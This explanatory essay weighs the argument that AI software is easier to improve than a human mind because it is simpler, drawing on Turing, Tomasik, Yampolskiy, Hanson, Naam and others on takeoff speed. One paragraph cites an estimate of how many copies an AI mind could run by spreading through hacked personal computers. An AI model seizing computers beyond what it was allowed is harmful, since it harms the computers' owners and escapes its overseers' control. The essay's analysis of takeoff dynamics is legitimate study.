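# Is AI software easier to improve than a human mind because it is simpler? The complexity argument and its critics

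## The argument, and what "simple" and "improve" can mean in it

The complexity argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) software is easier to improve than a human mind, because an AI system is simpler and simple things are easier to improve than complicated ones. How hard AI software is to improve matters a good deal to how fast an "intelligence explosion" would go, if it happened at all. The mathematician I. J. Good used that term in 1965 for the runaway improvement that might follow if a machine became better than people at all intellectual tasks. He pointed out that designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a still better one.

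Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Simpler systems are easier to modify for the better.
2. AI systems are simpler than human minds.
3. So AI software is easier to improve than a human mind.

Several authors have each made part of the argument, and some of them would reject other parts. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed programming an imitation of a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain would turn out to hold "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) puts this passage at the start of the tradition. Turing's claim about simplicity is awkward for the argument, because he was guessing that the human child's brain is simple too. Nick Bostrom lists "editability" among the advantages of a software mind, and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences,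 Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) adds that designers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify.

Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, defends the premise that simple systems are easier to improve but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that startups exist because they have less legacy software than big companies and so can make radical changes faster. He takes this as a reason to expect slow progress from an AI that has itself become a big system. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, come close to the original argument's conclusion without appealing to simplicity. They argue that an AI that understood its own software as well as a person does could improve it further than people have, because it could connect directly to programming tools. If the software still proved too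 complex, the AI could leave it alone and move to faster hardware.

### Easier than a brain, or easy?

Writers often shift between the comparative claim that AI is easier to improve than a human brain and the absolute claim that AI is easy to improve, but the evidence for the two claims is quite different.

There are good reasons to think AI software is easier to improve than a human mind. A commenter in the online discussion *The first AI probably won't be very smart* pointed to the debugging cycle, the time a programmer needs to find out whether a fix works. Anyone who changed a few letters of human DNA to make a person smarter would wait years for the result, whereas a programmer can often recompile and check. The commenter also called DNA "really bad source code", because biologists can barely read it. Quick tests and readable code are separate from size, and could make AI easier to improve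 even if it were as complex as a brain.

Brains are very hard to improve, so AI software could be easier to improve than a brain and still be hard to improve. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before society can react, requires the absolute claim that AI is easy to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which tries to formalize Good's idea, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to build better minds.

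Tomasik gives a stylised version in two equations. Let *I*(*t*) stand for the intelligence of AI systems at time *t*. While people do the engineering at a constant level of skill *c*, progress is steady:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c, \qquad I(t) = ct + \text{constant}.$$

Once AI systems do the engineering, the rate of progress grows with their intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI, \qquad I(t) = Ae^{kt}.$$

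The second curve is exponential and looks explosive, but its speed depends on *k*, the rate of improvement that a given amount of intelligence produces. Intelligence doubles every (ln 2)/*k* years. Suppose, for illustration, that brains improving brains would double their intelligence once in a million years, and that AI software is a thousand times easier to improve. Then AI would double its intelligence once in a thousand years, too slowly for anyone alive to notice a takeoff, even though it is far easier to improve than a brain.

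Tomasik is wary of the equations. Steady human progress might outpace a slow exponential for a long time, and *k* might not stay constant, because the systems could become so complicated that even small improvements take ages. The absolute claim therefore requires adding a premise to the three-step argument, that AI software is simple enough to improve quickly and stays that way as it improves. Tomasik also notes that present systems are far simpler than human-level ones will be, and an intelligence explosion would require those later systems to improve rapidly.

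### The three layers of an AI system

Current AI systems have three layers, and "AI software is simple" can be true of one layer and false of another.

In ordinary programming, developers write the instructions for a task. Modern AI relies on deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from data instead of hand-written instructions. The data pass through layers of connected nodes, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths are numbers called weights.

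The **training code** is the human-readable program that runs this process. It defines the network, feeds in the data and applies the corrections. It can be short. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a small ChatGPT-style system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, with around 8,000 lines of code in total, including the training code, which a user can train for about $100. A programmer can edit such code in moments but needs a training run to learn whether the edit helped. In a later project, Karpathy (2026) had an AI agent repeat this cycle all night. The agent changes the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improved. Developing a leading system from scratch, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

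The **weights** are the numbers that training produces, and they hold most of what the model can do. A developer who wants different weights normally trains the model further, choosing new examples or feedback and letting an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that change themselves, says such updates are slow and require a lot of computation, but have stable effects that spread across the model's abilities. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a more direct attempt, in which a language model (a model trained to predict and produce text) writes a program that edits the weights. In earlier methods, the model chose only the training data or the training recipe. The system accepts an edit only if the changed model passes a fixed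 external check on problems the editing model never sees.

The **scaffold** is the ordinary software around the model. It consists of the model's standing instructions, its memory, the tools it can call and the logic that connects them. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, *A* = (*θ*, *Σ*), with *θ* for the weights and *Σ* for the scaffold, and classify the field's methods by which of the two they change. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. For example, a developer can rewrite an instruction, try it, and put the old one back.

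Improving the scaffold alone can probably take a system only so far. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that for any fixed set of weights *W* there is a best quality, *V*\*(*W*), that no scaffold within the model's reach can exceed. If so, endless improvement requires raising *V*\*(*W*) itself by changing the weights or the design of the network. The same paper warns against treating fixed weights as proof that a system will level off soon, because a growing scaffold can keep bringing new programs within reach. The limit may therefore be far above the system's current quality.

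This arrangement is awkward for the complexity argument because most of the ability is in the weights, which nobody writes line by line. Only the training code and the scaffold are layers that people can read and edit like any other program.

### Three measures of complexity

"Simpler" needs a measure, and the literature uses at least three without always saying which.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a system completely. Kolmogorov complexity, a related mathematical measure, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. It comes up in arguments about self-improving AI. In the forum thread *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, participants dispute the claim that a more intelligent program must have higher Kolmogorov complexity. One objects that a program can become more capable by consulting Wikipedia, without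 its own code getting longer.

In the everyday sense, a system is simpler if it has a smaller *number of parts*. Yampolskiy relies on this sense when he argues that more complex systems have more components, so they need more matter and therefore face a physical limit.

*Coupling* is the degree to which changing one part of a system forces changes in others. Engineers call a design with little coupling modular. Loosemore gives an example of high coupling, an AI whose working memory requires every element to connect to every other. With *n* elements, that makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so doubling the number of elements roughly quadruples the number of connections. Loosemore concedes that such a memory could be very hard to enlarge.

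These measures can give very different results. A black-and-white chequerboard floor of a million tiles has a million parts, but one short sentence can describe it. The difference that matters most for improvement involves coupling, as the next example shows.

Suppose a building has 10,000 rooms, each with a thermostat that has 256 possible settings, and no room affects any other. Recording every setting takes 8 bits per room, or 80,000 bits in all. Now suppose a twenty-line program has 40 on/off switches and combines them so that flipping any one changes the effect of all the others. The program's text might take 8,000 bits. By description length, the building is ten times as complex as the program, and by number of parts the difference is even larger.

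Yet the building is easy to improve. Somebody who knows nothing about heating can set every thermostat to its lowest value, check how comfortable each room is, move every thermostat up a notch and check again. After 256 rounds, the best setting for every room is known, and improving one room never makes another worse. The program has 2⁴⁰ combinations of switches, about 1.1 trillion, and knowing a good combination doesn't help anyone find a better one. Early gains are easy, since half of all combinations beat the median one, but the search gets steadily harder. Beating a combination that is already in the top millionth takes about a million random tries.

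Real software lies somewhere between the two, and a programmer who understood the twenty lines might do better than random trial. Still, the example shows a weakness in the argument. The claim that simpler systems are easier to improve is most believable if "simpler" means less coupled, but the claim that AI systems are simpler than minds is most believable if it means having fewer parts or a shorter description. The conclusion follows only if "simpler" means the same thing in both claims, so a defender of the argument has to specify which meaning is intended.

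### What counts as improving

"Improve" can also mean different things. Yampolskiy distinguishes gains in efficiency (solving the same problems faster or with less memory) from gains in accuracy, and notes that both are easy to judge in a program built for one task. A general-purpose system is harder to score because an update that helps in one area may hurt in another. Whether the new version is better overall depends on how much weight each area gets.

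He also sorts software that changes itself into three levels. *Self-modification* alters the program without making it better. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but still do the same thing. *Self-improvement* makes the program better at its job, usually by tuning it within a fixed design, as when a genetic algorithm breeds and selects candidate solutions. In *recursive self-improvement*, each improvement must also raise the system's ability to make the next one. By this standard, a system that buys itself more memory has not improved recursively, though one that invents a faster kind of memory might have.

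Software that is easy to modify is not necessarily easy to improve. Computer viruses, for example, were rewriting their own code decades before any program became smarter by doing so.

Yampolskiy's best illustration of a stall is an optimising compiler, a program that takes source code and produces a faster version of it. Running the compiler on its own source code makes it faster, perhaps by 20 per cent. Running the improved version on itself might gain another 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds the gain is zero. These figures are only illustrative. The case is close to ideal for the complexity argument because the compiler has human-written source code, quick tests and a clear measure of success. It is far easier to improve than a brain, but its self-improvement still stops, because a faster compiler does the same optimising in less time and doesn't find new ways to optimise.

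In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the recursive level. Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with AI research and so produces better AI, which then helps more. In the narrowest form of this process, AI systems write better code and designs for the next generation. No single program has to rewrite itself. This broader sense fits present practice better, and it means the complexity argument has to cover everything being improved, including the training code, the weights and scaffolds of successive models, and the tools that people and AI systems use to build them.

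Changing the definition still leaves open whether a system can deliberately invent a successor that is "more capable and so a more complex system", which Yampolskiy calls the fundamental open problem of the field. He assumes that a more capable system must be more complex, and people dispute this in the forum thread on Kolmogorov complexity. If this assumption is right, the complexity argument's premise that simpler systems are easier to improve counts against a fast takeoff, because each improvement makes the system more complex and the next improvement harder.

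## The case that AI software is easier to improve than a human mind

People who think AI software is easier to improve than a human mind have four main reasons. An AI may need less built-in mechanism than a brain, its designers can make its design readable, experiments on software are quick and easy to undo, and the same software can run on better hardware. Only the first reason is about simplicity. The others could be true of an AI as complicated as a brain.

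### Less mechanism

Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind as a quicker way to build a machine that could play the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. He doubted that such a machine would need more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could write roughly a billion, provided none of their work had to be thrown away. If the programmers wrote only the child's mind, teachers could supply the rest.

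Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be any good. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster. Useful mutations arise by chance in evolution, whereas an experimenter who has traced a weakness to its cause "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

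Turing's plan for a child machine depends only partly on the machine being simple. Having little mechanism makes the first version quick to write, but the improvement comes from comparing machines and diagnosing their faults, which an experimenter could also do with a large machine. Turing thought a designer might make the child machine as simple as possible or might build in a complete system of logical inference.

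The machine also stops being simple once it has learned something. Turing called mechanism and writing "almost synonymous" for his purposes, so writing on the blank sheets adds mechanism. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine. Today's systems fit this description rather well, since their training code is short and nobody wrote their weights. The advantage of having little mechanism therefore applies only to the starting program. It still helps, because one change to a few thousand lines of training code can improve every model the code produces.

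Small programs alone did not produce much progress in self-improvement, though. Self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely then failed for half a century, and the hope came to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Those programs were far simpler than a brain by any measure, so they can't have failed for lack of simplicity.

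### A readable design

To modify itself, a mind has to understand its own workings well enough to know which changes make sense. Sotala points out that an AI might be able to read its own design documents, while no such documents exist for a human brain. His simplest case is an AI that uses a standard algorithm, comes across a paper describing a better version, and replaces its own. The replacement works if nothing else in the system depends on how the algorithm does its job. This requires modularity, which even a very large system can have.

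Better algorithms can improve software enormously. Sotala cites a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which describes a benchmark problem in production planning where performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. Nobody has improved a brain by anything close to this much. However, this benchmark could be unusually favourable, and production planning is a long way from general intelligence.

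Designers can also add whole new parts to AI software. Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a list of software advantages that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He observes that seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. People have no such machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they rely on clumsy general-purpose thinking. An AI could have modules for all of these.

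Sotala describes one such module that Yudkowsky proposed, a "codic cortex" that would process program code the way the visual cortex processes images. People see a blue object as blue whether the light is yellow or red. Similarly, a codic cortex would recognise two differently written programs for the Fibonacci sequence as the same piece of code. Sotala adds that improving a module that creates new modules would have an outsized effect.

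Adding a codic cortex to a mind makes it more complicated. Here the case for easy improvement conflicts with the complexity argument, because one of the main ways to improve a mind is to make it more complicated.

Sotala admits that many of the advantages he lists shrink if digital minds are hard to understand and modify. General intelligence might follow from a compact theory, as relativity does, or it might be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks, in which case he thinks improving minds could be difficult and slow.

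### Quick experiments

Experimenters can try changes to a system they don't understand and see what happens. Bostrom uses "editability" to mean that it is easier to experiment with variations in software than in living brain tissue. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification. The experimenters would test each copy intensively over a long period, then delete those whose modification was harmful or had no effect. If a change went wrong, the original would still be there, whereas a person whose brain surgery goes wrong has no backup.

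How much this matters depends on how long one experiment takes, which the online discussion *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* calls the "debugging cycle". Suppose an experimenter edits an embryo's DNA and tests the child's intelligence at age six. Including nine months of pregnancy, one round takes 6.75 years. Testing how well the person works as an adult would take even longer, since Sotala puts the wait before productive work at close to two or even three decades.

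For software, the time depends mainly on how long the model takes to train. Karpathy's overnight loop trains a small model for five minutes per experiment. For a large model, we assume that training and testing take three months. The table shows how many rounds an experimenter could finish one after another in ten years, not counting the time spent thinking of each change.

| Experiment | Time per round | Rounds finished in ten years |
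|---|---|---|
| Edit DNA, judge the adult's work | 20 years or more | 0 |
| Edit DNA, test the child at six | 6.75 years | 1 |
| Change a large AI model | 3 months | 40 |
| Change a small AI model | 5 minutes | about 1,050,000 |

Software has a large advantage in both cases, but 40 rounds is far fewer than a million. The million rounds are useful for building a leading system only if changes that help a small model also help a large one. Complexity matters indirectly, because larger models take longer to train and so allow fewer experiments.

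Rounds also differ from trials, since one round can include many trials. In principle, one round of the genetic experiment could include a thousand embryos, and a company with enough computers could test a thousand models at once. Running more trials in a round raises the chance that one works, while running more rounds lets the experimenter learn from a failure before planning the next attempt, as Turing's experimenter does when tracing a weakness to its cause.

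Quick trials help even when nobody can learn from a failure, as with the earlier program of 40 tangled switches. In such a program, the best of *N* random tries will typically rank around the top 1/*N* of all combinations. A thousand edited embryos would reach about the top thousandth, and a million five-minute runs about the top millionth. The same computer would have to run for a century to reach the top ten-millionth. Fast experiments can therefore make up for much of the complexity, but with quickly diminishing returns.

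Being software doesn't guarantee a short experimental cycle, either. Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If it also took twenty years, an experimenter couldn't finish one round in a decade. Turing noted that machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. If the machine learned a thousand times faster than a child, a twenty-year education would take about a week, and an experimenter could run about 500 rounds in a decade. No human teacher could keep up, so the machine would have to learn from recorded material or from other machines.

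Running copies also takes computing power, which limits how many there can be. Sotala estimates the number for a mind that spreads by hacking into personal computers. If the mind needed 10¹³ calculations per second and spread as well as the best malware, he suggests it could run 12,000 copies of itself, given computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. That would provide many experimental subjects, but far fewer than millions.

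### Why people haven't rewritten themselves

The original poster in *The first AI probably won't be very smart* objected that humans can already read their own source code, since anyone could buy a copy of their genome for a few thousand dollars in 2014. Nobody has used it to set off an intelligence explosion, and the idea seems laughable. An AI that can read its own code might be just as unable to use it to improve itself.

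One commenter complained that DNA is bad source code. Another thought the important thing was being able to write to a mind as well as read it. Simulated brains and AI systems could probably get write access to themselves, but biological humans probably never will. The same commenter added that DNA is really the code for "the robot that builds your brain", not for the brain itself, so reading it may not reveal much about how the brain thinks.

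These are good answers to the objection, but they cast doubt on the idea that simplicity is what matters. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Many video games are larger. By description length, the genome is far simpler than the brain it helps to build, yet it is extremely hard to improve because people can't read it, tests take years, and many biological steps separate any letter from its effect on thought.

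Part of this applies to AI, since nobody writes weights for other people to read. A commenter in the same thread said that people had taken a long time to understand addition circuits that an evolutionary algorithm had designed on a reprogrammable chip. Addition is about the simplest job a circuit can have, and engineers could inspect and change everything on the chip, but the circuits were still hard to follow because no person had designed them. The reply about bad source code therefore works much better for the training code and the scaffold than for the weights.

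In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce is more hopeful about biology. He expects people to use narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) to "debug human source code", starting with individual genes, then clusters, and eventually hundreds of genes at a time, with each improvement helping to produce the next. He could be right that AI will make the genome readable. That would make each experiment more likely to succeed, and researchers can also learn something from the genetic differences between people already alive. But a child with new genes would still take years to grow up, while the same AI tools could speed up work on software.

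### Better hardware

The same program can run on a larger computer, but a person can't move to a larger brain. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a human brain, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. In a list that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts the peak speed of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles per second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion.

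A commenter on *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argued that faster hardware alone could start a slow intelligence explosion. The commenter reasoned that Moore's law, the trend for chips to get denser and cheaper, would make a human-level AI run at twice human speed within about 18 months even if nobody improved the software. The original poster replied that newer chips were mostly offering more processors rather than faster ones.

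More processors don't always make one program much faster. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show why. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can be split among processors and the rest has to happen in order, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}.$$

If 95 per cent of an AI's thinking can be split up among processors, a thousand processors would make it about 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times faster. Commenters pointed out that the brain does a great deal of its work in parallel, so the share that can be split up might be very high for a mind. This limit doesn't restrict experiments much, because separate copies of a program don't have to wait for one another. A thousand times as many processors can test roughly a thousand times as many versions.

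New hardware improves an AI system without improving its software. Better hardware therefore supports the claim that AI is easier to improve than a person, but it supports the claim about software only by making experiments on the software cheaper.

### A mind as complex as ours, in software

Whole brain emulation is a good test of how much simplicity matters. An emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. It would be as complex as a human mind because it copies one. If AI were easy to improve only because it was simple, an emulation should be about as hard to improve as a brain.

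Bostrom thinks software would be much easier to improve than a human mind, and his example of editability in the list at AI Impacts is a brain emulation. An experimenter could add neurons to one area of the simulated cortex, or make the neurons there more or less excitable, and watch what happened. This wouldn't require a theory of the whole brain. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), also count emulations as more editable than people, and suggest that a modular, transparent AI could be easier still to edit.

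Sotala likewise thinks that modification "may be harder for uploads" than for a designed AI, especially if people build them before they fully understand the brain. Experimenters could access every simulated neuron in an emulation but would have no documentation explaining what the neurons were for. Even so, he thinks uploads could experiment on copies of themselves, for instance by imitating the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering.

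A brain emulation would have no less mechanism than a brain, and its design would not be readable, but experiments on it would be quick and its hardware could be replaced. Quick experiments and replaceable hardware seem enough to make it easier to improve than a living brain. If so, an AI can be easier to improve than a human mind without being simpler.

Bostrom expects that copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases, so that each copy had whatever any other had learned in the past hour. He thinks the first brain emulations couldn't easily exchange memories this way, because direct transfer needs a standard format and brains don't share one.

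Emulations could also need a lot of computing power. Sotala quotes estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations per second for an emulation in real time, and of 10¹⁴ or less for an AI that didn't have to copy biology. Even at the lowest estimate for an emulation, a computer that could run one emulation could run 10,000 AIs that each needed 10¹⁴. These estimates are old and very uncertain, but they show how a leaner design could help even someone who improved it purely by trial and error.

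More recent versions of the case don't need to assume that AI software is simpler than a human mind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers future AI systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to running experiments and training new systems. It argues that the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to take more work than the last. That could happen even with very complicated systems, as long as the productivity of the AIs doing the research grew fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty.

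A critic therefore needs to show both that a human-level AI would be complex and that its complexity would cancel out the other advantages. Complexity could do this, for example, by making the design unreadable, the experiments too slow, or useful changes so rare that even a million trials would find few of them. Tomasik's worry that small improvements to a large enough AI could take a very long time is of this kind.

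## The case that a capable AI would be too complex to improve easily

Supporters of an intelligence explosion expect something special to happen once machines can read and change their own code. Tomasik replies that people can already read the code of present AI systems and use it to improve them. Those systems are much simpler than a human-level AI would be, and much less intelligent than their designers. It is usually easier to improve something far dumber than yourself than something as smart as you are, so he thinks AI should, if anything, be "exploding" faster now than it will later.

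AI researchers can imitate human intelligence, but a human-level AI trying to surpass itself would have no smarter mind to study. Tomasik compares present AI to a company chasing the market leader. The chasing company knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart, whereas the leader has to come up with something new.

### The improver and the system

Tomasik's argument depends on the improver's ability relative to the system's complexity, while the complexity argument depends only on the system. An experienced engineer might double the speed of a 500-line program in an afternoon while a first-year student makes no progress, even though the program is equally simple in both cases.

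A rough formula makes the difference clearer. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, *a* the ability of whoever is improving it, and *S* the complexity of the system. Suppose that progress is proportional to ability and inversely proportional to complexity:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Tomasik's equations for human engineers (*dI*/*dt* = *c*) and for AI engineers (*dI*/*dt* = *kI*) are both special cases in which *S* is constant. If an AI does the engineering, so that *a* = *I*, and its complexity rises in proportion to its intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate, as it does with human engineers. If complexity rises with the square of intelligence, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as long as the one before. On this formula, growth is exponential only if the AI becomes smarter without becoming harder to improve.

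Tomasik doubts that this would happen, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson on several cases where improvements led to further improvements without runaway growth. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but the gains usually slow down. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the last century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise was steady. For decades, engineers used better and better computers to design chips, yet Moore's law didn't speed up, because chips also got harder to design, which means that *a* and *S* in the formula rose together.

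Tomasik also weakens his own comparison by noting that Einstein would make faster progress with a million village idiots working for him than alone, and that software tools already play the part of the village idiots. If human intelligence is 1 and an AI able to build smarter AI is 2, he thinks these tools are taking us through 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The improver is therefore a team of people and machines, and its ability doesn't drop when the machines take over more of the work. His remaining argument is that AI gets harder to improve as it becomes more capable, which would slow human engineers down too.

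### Thousands of details

Tomasik uses Microsoft Office to suggest how complex a human-level AI might be. He thinks thousands of developers work on Office, yet it is far simpler than a mammal's brain, which has a great many small parts that evolution has fine-tuned. If an AI needs parts like these, somebody will have to tune them. Tomasik expects settings that work early in an AI's development to fail later, so each stage would need its own tuning.

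Office also shows how old features make new ones harder to add. In *Complexity and Strategy in Microsoft Office*, Tsai (2017) quotes Terry Crowley, a former head of Office development, who recalls a preview feature in FrontPage, Microsoft's web-page editor. The original programming was fine, but whenever the team added something else, they had to work out how it should behave in the preview. In another case, the Word team's estimate for a set of visual features was many times the PowerPoint team's, partly because PowerPoint's code was better structured.

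Coupling causes the trouble in these cases, and it is a large part of the legacy baggage that Tomasik thinks start-ups escape. He suggests that a self-improving AI could create virtual start-ups inside itself to test radical designs. It would still have to prove that a new design worked and then move the old system over to it, which might take a while.

Hanson came to a similar view from his own time in AI research. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson defined intelligence as average ability over many mental tasks. He argued that a system good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Programmers spend much of their effort writing modules that closely resemble old ones but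 work in a slightly different context, because software is fragile and more general versions are hard to write. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice between reasonable architectures (the overall designs of systems) make a huge difference. He thought getting lots of details right mattered much more in most big systems.

Hanson gives a broader reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He says academics like to reduce their subjects to a simple essence, but organisms and industries progress through many small advances, and he expects intelligence to be more like them.

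Hanson disputed only the claim that a single small project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks, which is narrower than the complexity argument. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up economic growth. Crowley's experience suggests that architecture can greatly affect how hard a system is to change later, even if it has little effect on how well the system performs today.

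Yudkowsky's counterexample, which Tomasik discusses, is DeepMind's Atari player. The program learned dozens of video games by looking at the screen, with no adjustments for particular games, so one good architecture replaced many specialised modules. Tomasik replies that few people had been trying to build specialised programs for most of those games. The 2015 program played *Ms. Pac-Man* below human level, and in 2017 researchers at Microsoft beat the game by concentrating on it alone. DeepMind's program also scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and did better only after researchers added a kind of curiosity that encouraged exploration.

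Deep learning has since favoured Yudkowsky's side of this exchange. Tomasik had considered a simple "meta-algorithm" that would let an AI fine-tune all its own details, and guessed that running it would take a huge amount of computation, as evolution did. Modern training is roughly such a method, since gradient descent fills in the details. It does take a huge amount of computation, as Tomasik guessed, but nobody has to write the thousands of modules by hand. Hanson's guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" now looks much too slow.

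### Programs that ran out of steam

Critics can also point to programs that were designed to improve themselves but stopped making progress. Hall says people who speak of the "bootstrap fallacy" most often mention AM and Eurisko, two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko could also revise its own search rules. Hall thinks they came closer than other early programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Both seemed to work well at first, then stalled. Genetic programming, which develops programs through mutation and selection, reached a similar limit.

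Hall's explanation is that a successful search makes the next search harder. When the program finds something useful, it adds it to what it has, which gives it more possibilities to explore. For example, a program with 100 concepts can combine them into 4,950 pairs, and one with 1,000 can make 499,500. Unless the program gets better at choosing where to look, ten times as many concepts means about a hundred times as much searching.

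If Hall is right, a program that starts out simple can still stall because of the complexity it creates. But he notes that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so he infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex. He thinks programmers could probably adapt that technique for software once they understood it.

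In Hanson's account, quoted in the online post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He therefore started Cyc, a project to write knowledge into a program by hand. On this view, Eurisko was too simple to keep improving because it lacked the knowledge to learn from.

Hall mentions a related idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, the "complexity barrier", which is an obstacle for simple machines rather than complicated ones. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build others as complex as themselves or more so. The limit arises because a machine that builds another seems to need a description of the product as well as the equipment to build it. Hall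 says that von Neumann began studying self-replication because he was looking for machines that could get past the barrier.

In the end, Hall rejects the claim that unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy. A chimpanzee will never build a chimp-level AI however long it tries, and a single human mind might also be too limited, since people get set in their ways and eventually die. The scientific community has no such obvious limit, because its members have different biases and some will find the right approach even if most don't. Hall concludes that a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, could keep improving indefinitely.

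He took this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, because an AI of average human ability wouldn't be enough to start one. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was one of the weakest parts of the field in 2007. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well, so the delay he expected may be much shorter.

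### Naam's arithmetic

These examples suggest that improvement gets harder, but not how quickly. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam tries to quantify this, starting with chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the quickest approximate methods scale as *N*², so a problem twice as large takes four times as much work. This is *computational* complexity, which describes how work grows with the size of a problem and can be high even when the program is very simple.

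Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an *N*² problem. In his example, a human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, which takes 2² = 4 units of work. The AI is twice as able as the team, so in the same time it can do 8 units, enough to design a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. This is a gain of 41 per cent, which Naam rounds to 40. The successor can do about 11.3 units and design a mind of intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. The gains keep shrinking as intelligence approaches 4. An AI at that level could do 16 units, just enough to design another mind of intelligence 4, so the whole process only doubles the intelligence of the first AI.

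The same calculation works for other levels of difficulty. If the work needed grows as intelligence to the power *p*, then

$$I_{n+1}^{\,p} = 2^p\, I_n, \qquad I_1 = 2.$$

Each generation multiplies intelligence by the *p*-th root of the previous generation's factor. For any *p* above 1, the total gain over the first AI is 2^(1/(*p*−1)).

| Exponent *p* | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Final level, compared with the first AI |
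|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 88% | 77% | 68% | 1,024 times |
| 2 | 41% | 19% | 9% | 2 times |
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 3% | 1.41 times |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. That condition is fairly loose, since an exponent of 1.1 still produces an AI about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. The right exponent for designing general intelligence is unknown, although researchers have estimated the returns to narrower kinds of AI software research. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to the Drake equation for alien civilisations, where the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

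Naam's real-world example is the chip maker Intel. It uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's law, but the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant.

Intel did much better than an AI in Naam's model with *p* = 2. Doubling at a constant rate is exponential growth, which that model rules out. One reason Intel did better is that the chip industry kept adding people and money, which Naam's model doesn't allow for.

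### What the model leaves out

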